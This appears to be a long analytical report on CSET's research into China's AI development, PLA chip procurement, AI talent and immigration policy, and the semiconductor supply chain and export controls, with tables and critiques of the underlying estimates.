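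Hannas and Chang have also studied the routes to general AI that China is pursuing besides language models. In 2025 they published a study of Chinese scientists who doubt that such models can lead to artificial general intelligence, and another, with Daniel Chou, on embodied AI in the city of Wuhan. Embodied AI learns by sensing and acting in the physical world, for example through a robot, instead of mainly from text. Wuhan's authorities support its use in industry, commerce and public administration, and Hannas, Chang and Chou see the real-world data this would produce as a possible route to general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, a prominent advocate of alternatives to large language models, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead an institute for general AI in Beijing. The premier's annual report to the national legislature in March 2025 also named embodied AI among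 the industries of the future.

This is good evidence that capable Chinese scientists are following other routes with official support, but weaker evidence that the state is counting on those routes to reach general AI or that the routes are working. Robots are useful in factories and warehouses whether or not they lead to general AI, and China has the world's largest manufacturing industry in which to use them. Skeptics point to the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which set targets for using AI across the economy and society but none for building general intelligence. Disagreement over how to translate the 2017 plan adds to the doubt about what the leadership intended.

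### The studies in Congress

The 2025 study reached Congress through the House committee on China, whose chairman spoke at the conference about it. A year earlier, the committee had reported on Chinese military links to federally funded research. Afterward, the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, each ended a partnership with a Chinese university. McFaul and colleagues cited that report and gave the committee new evidence on the same subject. They found that most of the private vendors and research institutions faced no American sanctions. In the 2020 data, only 8% of suppliers had been on an American control or sanctions list.

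The authors were wary of the obvious response, which was to list more of them, and warned that blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities could damage American science. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick said there was momentum toward "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". McFaul thought the range of technologies in the data showed "our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization".

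The oversight that CSET says the study informed concerned chips, and McFaul and Bresnick soon wrote about that subject directly. CSET published their article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, on April 20, 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss a package of bills on technology exports to China. They reported that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory had asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls, for radar and infrared research with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another unit wanted 10 million core hours of supercomputer time (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour) from a supplier that could provide Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick said they had found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware.

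These notices show that at least some PLA units wanted Nvidia's chips, although the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that China's military did not need them and could not rely on them. The authors acknowledged that the notices can't establish how many chips the PLA has or how much it depends on them. Many other requests called for Chinese technology.

McFaul and Bresnick also argued more broadly that slowing China's commercial AI companies should slow the PLA. China's best models come from these companies, many of which trained them on American-designed chips, and the PLA then adopts the models. But if Hannas is right that China has promising routes to advanced AI that rely less on huge language models, limits on chips will hold it back less than the procurement evidence suggests.

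## Counting AI talent and making the case on immigration

Much of the technology transfer that Hannas studies happens when people move between countries, but people who moved to the United States also built much of its strength in AI. From 2019, CSET's researchers studied where people with AI skills come from, where they go, and how much government policy can change either. Remco Zwetsloot led most of the early work before founding a fellowship organization that places experts in government. He and his colleagues concluded that the United States depends on foreign talent, that most foreign PhDs stay, and that easier immigration would improve national security.

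### Where the numbers come from

No official statistic counts people with AI skills, so CSET combined several partial sources. For a December 2019 report, it gathered career histories and immigration records. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) used a National Science Foundation survey that asks all new PhDs about their plans. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reported the results of CSET's own survey.

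| Source | What CSET used | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral surveys | NSF's yearly census of new PhDs and its two-yearly survey of a sample of earlier ones | People without a PhD, and many graduates living abroad, who reply less often |
| Career profiles | Histories of 2,000 recent AI PhDs and, later, online profiles of workers | People with little presence online |
| Visa records | 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals | Anyone whose employer never sponsored them |
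| Surveys of graduates | Answers from recent AI PhDs of top-ranked US programs | Graduates of other programs, and what people do later |

The largest gap in the data concerns master's students. American universities were producing about 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 PhDs, but no government survey tracked the master's graduates afterward. CSET's findings on retention therefore describe PhDs, the smallest and most specialized group. O'Brien (2024) estimated that about half of international master's graduates in all fields stay in the United States long-term, compared with three-quarters of PhDs and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. If those rates hold for AI, about 22,000 master's graduates and 750 PhDs leave each year.

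### Foreign-born students and founders

*Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) reported that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad, and that the number of American students in those programs had not grown since 1990. Immigrants also made up 59% of computer scientists with PhDs working in the United States.

To study founders, CSET's researchers looked at the 50 American startups that Forbes called the most promising in AI in 2019. They found that 33 of them (66%) had at least one immigrant founder, and that 72% of these immigrants had first come on student visas. A company with one immigrant among four founders counts the same as one founded entirely by immigrants, so the 66% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the founders were immigrants. A later CSET submission to the government shortened the finding to "founded by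 immigrants".

### How many PhDs stay

*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) has the center's fullest figures. It shows where people who completed PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from 2000 to 2015 were living in February 2017.

| Nationality | Graduates | Still in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 55,000 | 90% |
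| India | Nearly 28,000 | 87% |
| All others | About 95,000 | 66% |
| **Total** | **About 178,000** | **77%** |

The 2019 study of AI PhDs found a similar pattern. More than 80% stayed for at least five years. The share was over 90% for those from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, but only about 75% for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China.

Corrigan and his co-authors had planned to use NSF's 2019 survey, but used the 2017 one instead after the agency warned that too few graduates abroad had replied. The overall stay rate was 77% in both surveys. Their figures combine people who had 17 years to leave with people who had less than two. Of the 2000 to 2003 graduates, 73% remained, compared with 81% of the 2012 to 2015 graduates. Some of that difference will disappear as more of the younger graduates leave.

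Retention of Chinese graduates was very high, but it also fell in a way that the 90% average doesn't show. In 2017, 96% of those who had graduated in 2000 and 2001 were still in the country, compared with 85% of those who had graduated in 2010 and 2011, even though the later group had had less time to leave. The rate for the classes of 2014 and 2015 was 94%, but they had only just graduated.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues later checked the pattern with different data in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025). They linked dissertations to later publications and used the affiliations listed there to identify which country each graduate was in. About 10% of STEM PhDs had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15. These percentages include American graduates, so subtracting them from 100 doesn't give stay rates comparable to CSET's.

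Shvadron and colleagues call their findings consistent with the surveys, but their long-run figure is less reassuring than CSET's. The share of all graduates who left within 15 years was about half the share who were foreign. That means at most about half of the foreign graduates left, compared with 27% of the oldest classes in CSET's study. The real figure must be lower because some of those who left were American. Their study also covers only people who kept publishing, and academics may move abroad more readily than engineers in companies. But if NSF's survey misses people overseas, CSET's stay rates are probably somewhat too high.

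A more recent study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 top AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. These researchers had already built careers in the United States, so their choices are weak evidence of what today's students will do.

### The doctorate projection

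In August 2021 Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025 and American ones 39,959. For China they used the number of students starting a PhD. For every 100 who started, about 93 doctorates followed six years later, so the 83,134 entrants of 2019 gave about 77,000 graduates in 2025. The United States publishes no equivalent count of entrants. There they took the 33,759 doctorates of 2019 and assumed growth of 2.85% a year, the recent rate for new enrollments:

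33,759 × 1.0285⁶ ≈ 39,959

The headline that China would produce nearly twice as many depends on which fields count.

| Fields included, 2025 projection | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 39,959 | 77,179 | 1.9 |
| STEM without health sciences | 35,622 | 59,053 | 1.7 |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 49,538 | 61,326 | 1.2 |

Published results mostly use the broad science and engineering category, so they are best compared with the last row. AAU, an association of American research universities, reported about 53,000 Chinese doctorates in 2022 and 45,000 American ones in 2023. The American total was just under 46,000 in 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reimagining STEM Doctoral Training* (2026). That was about 5% below the 48,500 or so that steady growth toward CSET's figure would have produced. China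 was ahead of its projection, since it would have awarded about 47,000 in 2022 if science and engineering had grown at the rate CSET projected for STEM. CSET was right about the direction and, on these figures, probably underestimated how fast the gap would open.

Long-term averages can exaggerate recent growth. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) put China's growth in STEM PhDs since 2000 at about 9% a year, compared with 3% for the United States. But in CSET's data, China's growth slowed from about 14% a year in the 2000s to 4% a year between 2010 and 2019.

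Degree counts also don't measure ability. Zwetsloot and his co-authors noted that about 45% of China's PhDs came from its most elite universities and that most of the recent growth came from universities run by central ministries. Some studies suggested that most Chinese PhDs did little or no research in their jobs, but the same was true of more than half of American PhDs.

### From 28 million AI workers to 519,000

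Estimates of the AI workforce vary even more than counts of AI papers. In 2019, Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold found published global estimates of 22,000, 300,000 and more than 700,000. The lowest, from the Canadian company Element AI, covered researchers with PhDs. The others seemed to include people with basic machine learning or software skills.

In January 2021 CSET proposed a much wider definition of the U.S. AI workforce. It counted everyone in 54 occupations whose members helped develop AI products or could do so. The total was 14 million people in 2018, or 9% of American workers. This method works well with census data on pay, education and location, but it measures potential, so it includes every software developer, even those who have never worked on AI.

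The center replaced this definition in 2026. An "AI development job" now has to contribute directly to building AI systems and normally requires specialized knowledge. CSET includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) counted about 519,000 such workers, or 0.3% of the workforce. The old definition would have given nearly 28 million.

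To get the new figure, experts labeled 1,023 job advertisements by hand. The researchers then labeled another 50,000 using more than 60 rules, some based on keywords and some on prompts to language models. They trained a classifier on these advertisements and used it to sort 485 million more from 2010 to early 2026, of which 1.6 million were for AI development. To estimate the number of current workers, they assumed that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's workforce as of its advertisements. Since 52% of data scientist advertisements were for AI development, 100,000 working data scientists would add 52,000 to the total. Nobody has tested this assumption for AI. In a fast-growing field, new vacancies may involve more AI than existing jobs do, which would make the total too high.

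The classifier correctly labeled 99 of the 108 advertisements in its test, but that result is a poor guide to its accuracy on the full set, because AI jobs made up 42% of the test and only about 0.3% of all advertisements. In the test, it mislabeled 7 of the 63 other jobs as AI jobs. At that rate it would have reported more than 50 million AI jobs in the full set instead of 1.6 million, so it clearly does far better on ordinary vacancies. Yet mislabeling even one in 1,000 of them would add nearly 500,000 false matches, about 30% of the 1.6 million. A larger test using randomly chosen advertisements would show how accurate it is on the full set.

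CSET also uses the new definition in PATHWISE, a tool it built with support from the NobleReach Foundation, which works to bring technical talent into public service. For each state and metropolitan area, the tool shows how many AI and cybersecurity workers employers want, how many people already work in those fields, and which colleges produce relevant graduates. A state official can use it to see whether local colleges are training enough people for local employers.

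The data come from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements and online profiles, and from federal education statistics. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the data may miss jobs and people with no online presence. The tool also leaves out training that doesn't lead to a degree, and its education data lag behind its job data. As with CSET's merged corpus of papers, licensing terms keep outsiders from fully checking the results.

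### Why openness might be a security asset

Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019), in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, called America's ability to attract foreign talent "a unique and crucial national security advantage". The argument, which other CSET reports developed, runs as follows:

1. A country's strength in AI depends heavily on its skilled people.
2. The United States can't train enough of its own soon, because education programs take years or decades to work.
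3. Foreigners fill the gap without pushing Americans out of jobs.
4. The United States attracts and keeps such people far more easily than China does.
5. American visa rules drive some of them away and stop others from doing their most useful work.
6. Easier rules would therefore strengthen the United States against its rivals.

The comparison with China has strong support. International students earned 42% of American STEM doctorates in the 2010s, but made up only about 7% of doctoral enrollment in China in 2018. The claim about jobs is more open to dispute. CSET relied partly on executives who said they would hire both a qualified American and a qualified foreigner, but employers benefit from a larger supply of workers. *How The Trump Administration Can Strengthen Its New H-1B Reforms*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, argues that the law lets companies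 pay foreign workers below the prevailing wage. Arnold and his co-authors answered this kind of criticism by saying that companies with AI programs paid their foreign staff more than other sponsors did.

CSET's claim of a shortage of AI workers also became narrower. In 2019 its researchers wrote of significant shortages across AI. By 2025 they found the strongest evidence of a shortage among computer research scientists, whose numbers rose 73% between 2015 and 2019 while their average pay rose 27%.

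The weakest part of the argument is the claim that visa rules cause people to leave. The rules do make it difficult to stay. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets STEM graduates work for up to three years on a student visa. Many then need an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that most companies can get only through a lottery. The next stage is a green card, which gives permanent residence, but no country's citizens may receive more than 7% of those issued each year. One study projected that Indians applying in some categories in 2020 would wait more than 80 years.

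Yet by CSET's own account, these obstacles grew for two decades while retention did not measurably fall, and 87% of Indian PhDs stayed. Corrigan and his co-authors explained this partly by noting that everyone in the Indian backlog had applied in 2010 or later, so the damage might not show yet. In CSET's graduate survey, a third of the AI PhDs who had left said immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision. Visa rules also affect what people do if they stay. Among AI PhDs who joined companies, more than 40% of Americans chose small ones, compared with fewer than 20% of foreigners. This gap is stronger evidence for CSET's proposed startup visa than the retention data are for a warning of mass departures.

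### Students as a channel for technology transfer

The opposing argument is that a university laboratory may train people who later build a rival's weapons. CSET's own China specialists take this seriously. Hannas testified about Chinese technology transfer before a Senate committee in 2025, and his earlier work with Chang listed study abroad among the legal channels for such transfer.

High stay rates don't fully answer this concern. A scientist who lives in California but works each summer for a laboratory in Beijing counts as having stayed. The number who leave can also be a poor guide to harm. A 10% departure rate among 55,000 Chinese PhDs is about 5,500 people, and a few with rare knowledge could matter more than the rest combined.

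Arnold and his co-authors called illicit technology transfer a serious threat, but they thought immigration policy was "too blunt an instrument" to address it. They quoted an intelligence veteran who doubted that even 1% of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in the country were involved in theft. If 1% were, and officials could correctly classify 90% of both the guilty and the innocent, they would catch 3,240 of the 3,600 thieves but also flag 35,640 innocent people, so 11 out of 12 accusations would be wrong. Real screening would probably do worse, because few students arrive planning to steal, and the technology at risk may not exist yet.

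The immigration researchers recommended investigations, prosecutions and better cybersecurity aimed at known methods of technology transfer, and referred readers to a paper by the center's China analysts for details. CSET's December 2019 report added a government task force, more open-source intelligence and disclosure rules for foreign talent recruiters. The two groups disagreed less than one might expect from their subjects, since the China analysts Hannas and Chang also looked for specific channels of transfer.

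Arnold and his co-authors admitted that secrecy prevented them from judging whether existing screening worked. Corrigan and his co-authors were more confident in 2022, calling fears of a "reverse brain drain" of STEM PhDs largely unfounded. Corrigan told Axios (2022) that the government should still be wary of specific ties. The evidence supports CSET's case against blanket bans, but it doesn't show how much technology leaves the country through people who stay.

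Shvadron and colleagues offer a different reason for openness. American organizations account for about 70% of the patent citations to research that scientists do before leaving the United States, and 50% of the citations to their work afterward. The new country's share rises from 2% to 10%. Training someone who leaves can therefore still benefit American industry, although patent citations are weak evidence about military use.

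### What became policy

Arnold and his co-authors made more than a dozen recommendations in 2019. The Biden administration adopted several that it could carry out alone, while those that needed Congress failed.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make it easier for AI experts to qualify for "extraordinary ability" visas and national interest waivers | New guidance in 2022 favored STEM experts |
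| Respect earlier decisions when workers renew visas | The immigration agency restored this practice in 2021 |
| Keep a rule that admits startup founders | The government dropped its plan to abolish the rule in 2021 |
| End the limit on green cards per country | The House voted in 2022 to exempt STEM PhDs, but the final law left this out |
| Write OPT into law | Congress has not done so |
| Exempt AI graduates and researchers from visa caps | Congress has not done so |

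Universities, companies and immigration lawyers wanted many of the same changes, so it is hard to say how much CSET contributed.

In March 2025 the center tried again with the Trump administration, which had requested information about its planned AI Action Plan. Oschinski et al. (2025) responded with proposals on immigration in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*. CSET's annual report wrongly describes the request as one about high-skilled immigration. Two of the four authors worked at CSET, one at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more skilled immigration, and one at an immigration law firm.

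They adapted the argument to its audience, writing of "AI dominance" and cutting red tape. They wanted the government to add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations that lets employers skip part of the green card process, and to issue more than 300,000 unused green cards. They also proposed a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that recruited German scientists after the Second World War, in which the Pentagon would identify researchers at Chinese AI laboratories and try to hire them away. This proposal takes the security case for openness to its logical conclusion, but it would also bring in the people who most worry counterintelligence officers.

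The administration chose other priorities. The Action Plan proposed training for electricians and other skilled trades, and Lawfare reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, praised the recruitment of top scientists but offered no visa reform. In September 2025 Trump raised the H-1B application fee to $100,000, according to CSET's *Trump's $100K H-1B visa fee rattles Silicon Valley* (2025). The government also proposed favoring better-paid applicants in the H-1B lottery. CSET's researchers had written in 2019 that such a preference would indirectly help AI companies, but Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025), one of whom had worked on the March response, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. The government made the change final in December 2025.

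Students also face more uncertainty. In 2025 the government revived a plan to put a time limit on student status, which CSET had opposed in 2019. Joseph Edlow, then the nominee to run the immigration agency, told senators he would end OPT, according to Reason's *Trump Is Shutting Off America's Talent Pipeline* (2025). Clemens and his co-authors estimated that the fall in international student numbers they modeled would shrink the PhD-level STEM workforce by over 11%.

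By autumn 2026, CSET was warning of visa suspensions, entry restrictions and proposed changes to OPT. Its new study of 550 winners of major science and technology awards found that nearly half of the American recipients were immigrants, most of whom had first arrived as students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars. Its main study of stay rates covers graduates only through 2015, so it can't show how many people will stay under these rules.

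## Mapping the chip supply chain and arguing for export controls

CSET's researchers wanted the United States to stay open to foreign engineers, including Chinese ones, but took a harder line on exports of chipmaking machines. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher who later took a government post, worked with several colleagues from 2019 to 2021 to map the chip industry and find the goods that China needed but could not make. They then argued that the United States and its allies should stop selling China some of these goods.

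### How companies make a chip

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) reports that a single chip can take more than 1,000 steps to make and can cross borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer. Engineers first specify what the chip should do, plan its circuits, turn the plan into a physical layout and check that the layout will work. Until the 1970s they drew layouts by hand. A modern chip has billions of transistors (tiny switches), so designers now rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called core IP, from firms such as Britain's Arm.

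A chip factory, or fab, then builds the design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It adds one layer at a time:

1. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a film of material.
2. Another machine covers the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. A lithography tool shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist.
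4. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film below. For some layers, an ion implanter embeds atoms in the material instead.
5. The fab removes the remaining photoresist, cleans the layer and polishes it flat for the next one.

A chip may have dozens of layers, and inspection tools check for errors throughout. Finally, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, wire each one to a frame, seal it in a case and test it. This stage takes more labor and less expertise than the others, so companies long ago moved much of it to developing countries.

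Some companies, such as Intel, design and make their own chips. Others, including Nvidia, only design them and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The industry labels each generation of its technology, or node, in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The newest in 2020 was 5 nm. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

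### From market shares to chokepoints

Khan and his co-authors divided the industry into segments and credited each company's sales to the country of its headquarters. They also estimated how much of a chip's final value each segment adds. Their figures are for 2019.

| Segment | Share of value | US | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | <1% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
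| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 56% | 10% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 29% | 2% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Packaging and test equipment | 2.4% | 23% | 44% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 10% | 22% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 29% | 5% | 14% |

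A country's overall share of the supply chain is the average of its segment shares, weighted by each segment's value. China's 6% consisted of 2.7 percentage points from fabrication (7% of a segment that made up 38.4% of total value), 1.5 from design, 1.3 from packaging and about 0.5 from everything else. The United States had 39% and its allies together had 53%.

These totals are a poor guide to leverage. Design software adds only 1.5% of the value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without it, and American firms sell almost all of it. Khan and colleagues therefore looked for chokepoints, which they defined as items that advanced chips require and only the United States and its allies make. They used their own judgment to rate China's ability in each segment as high, moderate, low or minimal, and treated low and minimal ratings as signs of a chokepoint. For example, they rated China's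 ability as low in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train AI. China's only significant GPU designer had sales of $36 million in an $11.9 billion market, or 0.3%, and its products were several generations old.

Much of China's 7% share of fabrication was in older or simpler chips, so the overall figure hid a chokepoint in advanced ones. Only Intel, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung had significant capacity at 10 nm or below for logic chips, which perform calculations. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm and could process 6,000 wafers a month, about 0.2% of world logic capacity at 16 nm or below.

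For each chokepoint, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) listed the smallest group of countries that would have to cooperate to cut China off.

| Chokepoint | Countries needed |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the most advanced lithography tools | Netherlands |
| Argon fluoride immersion scanners, the next most advanced | Netherlands, Japan |
| Photoresists for both kinds of scanner | Japan, United States, South Korea |
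| Atomic layer etching tools | United States, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Advanced ion implanters | United States, Japan, Taiwan |
| Design software | United States |

Counting sales by company headquarters suits a study of export controls, because governments have the most authority over their own companies. It is less useful for judging who would lose production in a war. Chinese firms had 7% of fabrication sales in 2019, but factories in China had 20% of world capacity in 2020. Foreign companies owned more than two-fifths of the capacity in China.

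### Where China has gained

CSET turned this research into the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, launched in October 2022, days after the first broad American chip controls. It shows which countries and companies supply each tool or material. In July 2025, according to the Explorer's documentation, CSET replaced most of the 2019 figures with 2024 ones, drawn mainly from a commercial equipment database. The Explorer still assigns suppliers to countries by the parent company's headquarters, and a few segments have older data.

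The Explorer also shades concentrated markets, darkest if suppliers in one country have more than 75% of sales and medium if suppliers in three or fewer countries have 75%. By that test, design software in 2019 would get the darkest shade. Fabrication would get none because the top three countries had 74%, even though three companies controlled nearly all the most advanced logic capacity. Finding chokepoints therefore requires looking at individual tools and materials. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* mentions wafer bonders and ion implanters as two that get little publicity.

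The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* reports that Chinese equipment makers made notable gains between 2019 and 2024 in tools for polishing wafers flat, etching, cleaning, and deposition. Lithography remained a critical constraint. Khan had predicted this pattern in 2021, when he wrote that China's best prospects were in equipment other than lithography.

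Other sources make China look stronger, perhaps partly because they count differently. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives China 24% of wafer fabrication and 30% of assembly, testing and packaging, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and core IP. If the 24% includes foreign-owned factories in China, comparing it with CSET's 7% for 2019 would greatly exaggerate China's progress.

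New products can also create chokepoints. In 2021 Khan and his co-authors thought memory chip design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China, because memory chips are easier to make than logic chips and Chinese firms compete well on price. The research group Epoch AI now lists high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly, as a main chokepoint alongside TSMC's fabs and the EUV machines of the Dutch company ASML. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and none is Chinese.

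### What it costs to use older chips

Denying China the newest chips would achieve little if older ones could do the same work at a similar price. Khan and Alexander Mann examined this question in CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020) and gave two reasons why modern AI chips are better. The chips have smaller transistors, which run faster on less power, and their designs suit AI calculations, performing many at once and with less precise numbers.

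Designing a chip for AI can make it far more efficient. Khan and Mann wrote that an AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, offered a gain equivalent to 26 years of normal CPU progress. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and CPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.6 years.

For smaller transistors, they built a cost model around the P100, an Nvidia GPU from 2016. TSMC made it at 16 nm, with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimeters, and one wafer holds about 71.4 chips of that size. A 5 nm chip of the same area would hold 90.7 billion transistors, so matching it at 16 nm takes 5.9 times as much silicon. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a reprint of a TechSpot article, included the model's wafer prices, and the other rows below are calculated from them.

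| | 16/12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | $3,984 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price of one chip-sized piece (wafer ÷ 71.4) | $56 | $131 | $238 |
| Pieces needed for 90.7 billion transistors | 5.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Price of 90.7 billion transistors | $331 | $233 | $238 |

The older silicon costs only 39% more than the newest, and 7 nm is slightly cheaper than 5 nm. Other production costs don't change this comparison much. Design adds $108 to the cost of each 5 nm chip, and packaging and testing add $80, bringing the total to $426, according to *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020), an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷锋网.

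Khan and Mann concluded that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much to use overall as newer ones. Most of the gap comes from electricity. For example, a chip that draws 300 watts around the clock uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $790 over three years, nearly twice what the chip cost to make. If older chips needed ten times the energy for the same work, the electricity would cost $7,900, and the cost of making the chips would hardly matter.

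Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticized CSET's wafer prices because the model behind them assumed the same cost ratios and profit margins at every node. The model also wrote off about 25% of TSMC's capital each year, although TSMC spreads the cost of equipment evenly over five years and of buildings over ten. Jones, whose company sells rival cost models, found CSET's prices too low for 90 nm and too high for 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. Correcting both errors would make old chips more expensive and new ones cheaper, which would strengthen the report's main conclusion.

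*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), a companion brief, estimated that new manufacturing made chips at least 10 times as cost-effective and that AI-specific designs added a factor of 10 to 1,000, for a combined gain of 100 to 10,000 times. The combined figure compares a modern AI chip with an old general-purpose one. It overstates what controls on manufacturing could achieve, because a Chinese company limited to old fabs could still design AI-specific chips. The relevant figure for such controls is nearer to 10.

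### The case for controls and the early objections

CSET's papers of 2020 and 2021 depend on five premises: compute drives AI capability; older chips cost too much to be a practical substitute for new ones; a few allied firms control the equipment for making new chips; China can't replace that equipment soon; and the security gained outweighs the lost sales and any retaliation. Critics had reasons to doubt each premise well before the American export controls of October 2022.

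Khan pointed out that the amount of compute used to train leading AI systems had doubled every few months since 2012, and that compute accounted for nearly 30% of OpenAI's costs in 2017. But CSET itself describes AI as a triad of computing power, algorithms and data, and a laboratory with better algorithms can match a rival that has more chips. The usual reply is that good algorithms spread quickly through published papers, and whoever has the most compute then gains the most from them.

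This reply works for the largest AI systems but less well for weapons, many of which need only modest computing. Khan listed hypersonic and nuclear weapons among the technologies that benefit from state-of-the-art chips, but the United States designed its nuclear arsenal on computers less powerful than a modern phone.

A government may also be willing to pay the extra cost of using older chips. If a training run costs $10 million on new chips and $100 million on old ones, a state that spends $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry can afford a few such runs. A tenfold disadvantage in compute may also mean a fairly short delay. If the compute used by leading systems doubles every four months, a laboratory with a tenth as much is about 13 months (3.3 doublings) behind, provided its own budget grows as fast. CSET answered that AI competitiveness depends on many systems in daily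 use as well as a few flagship projects, and that costs on that scale would soon become unaffordable.

Clever design might also narrow the gap. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) estimated that Sunrise, a 40 nm AI chip, cost $0.43 for each trillion operations per second, against $0.66 for a 7 nm rival, partly because its memory sat close to the computing units. The comparison used peak speeds and the paper's own guesses at competitors' costs, so it shows that old nodes had room for improvement but not that they could support leading AI work. Later prices support CSET's view. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 on which Khan and Mann based their model, though that gain comes from better design as well as smaller transistors.

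The third premise poses a difficulty because some of the "allied" companies aren't American. No American company makes the two most important kinds of lithography scanner, and the Dutch and Japanese governments might refuse to restrict exports of them. The Dutch company ASML earned 15% of its revenue in China, and its Japanese rival Nikon earned 28%. If only the United States acted, Chinese fabs could buy some other tools from non-American suppliers, and American firms might move production abroad, as satellite makers had done under earlier export controls.

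Khan replied that the Dutch government had already decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's license to ship EUV scanners to China, and that the United States and Japan could still restrict other tools if the Netherlands went no further. He added that Washington could compensate companies, including allied ones, with research funding equal to their lost gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods). A firm that lost $100 million in sales but saved $55 million in production costs would receive $45 million.

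As a last resort, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to goods made abroad with American technology. When it restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2019, leading American chip companies lost revenue while Huawei turned to foreign suppliers. In 2020 the United States used the rule to require a license for sales to Huawei of chips from any fab that used American equipment, and TSMC complied. Khan thought this power should be used sparingly because it imposed on allies.

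China's ability to replace foreign tools depends partly on how much effort it puts into making its own. Only 8% of its early chip subsidies went to equipment and materials, compared with 65% for fabs. Controls would give Beijing a strong reason to raise the share for equipment and materials, and would give Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer buy foreign machines. Khan instead expected Chinese toolmakers to have fewer customers to sell to and learn from, because China would build fewer advanced fabs without foreign equipment.

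Khan also stressed how much China would have to do at once. China's main lithography company had reportedly developed a 90 nm tool and planned a 28 nm one, but no fab used its tools for mass production. Khan expected the 28 nm tool to process wafers less than a third as fast as leading machines. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools. China's later gains in etching and deposition show that it could replace some foreign tools within a few years, but its progress in lithography has so far fit CSET's forecast.

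The last premise is the hardest to test, because Khan quantified the costs but not the security gained. He argued that the costs for equipment makers would be temporary, because global demand for chips doesn't depend on where fabs are. If China did not build a fab, someone else eventually would, and would buy similar machines. This is reasonable for the long run, but China's subsidies had encouraged extra purchases, and equipment makers would lose those sales permanently.

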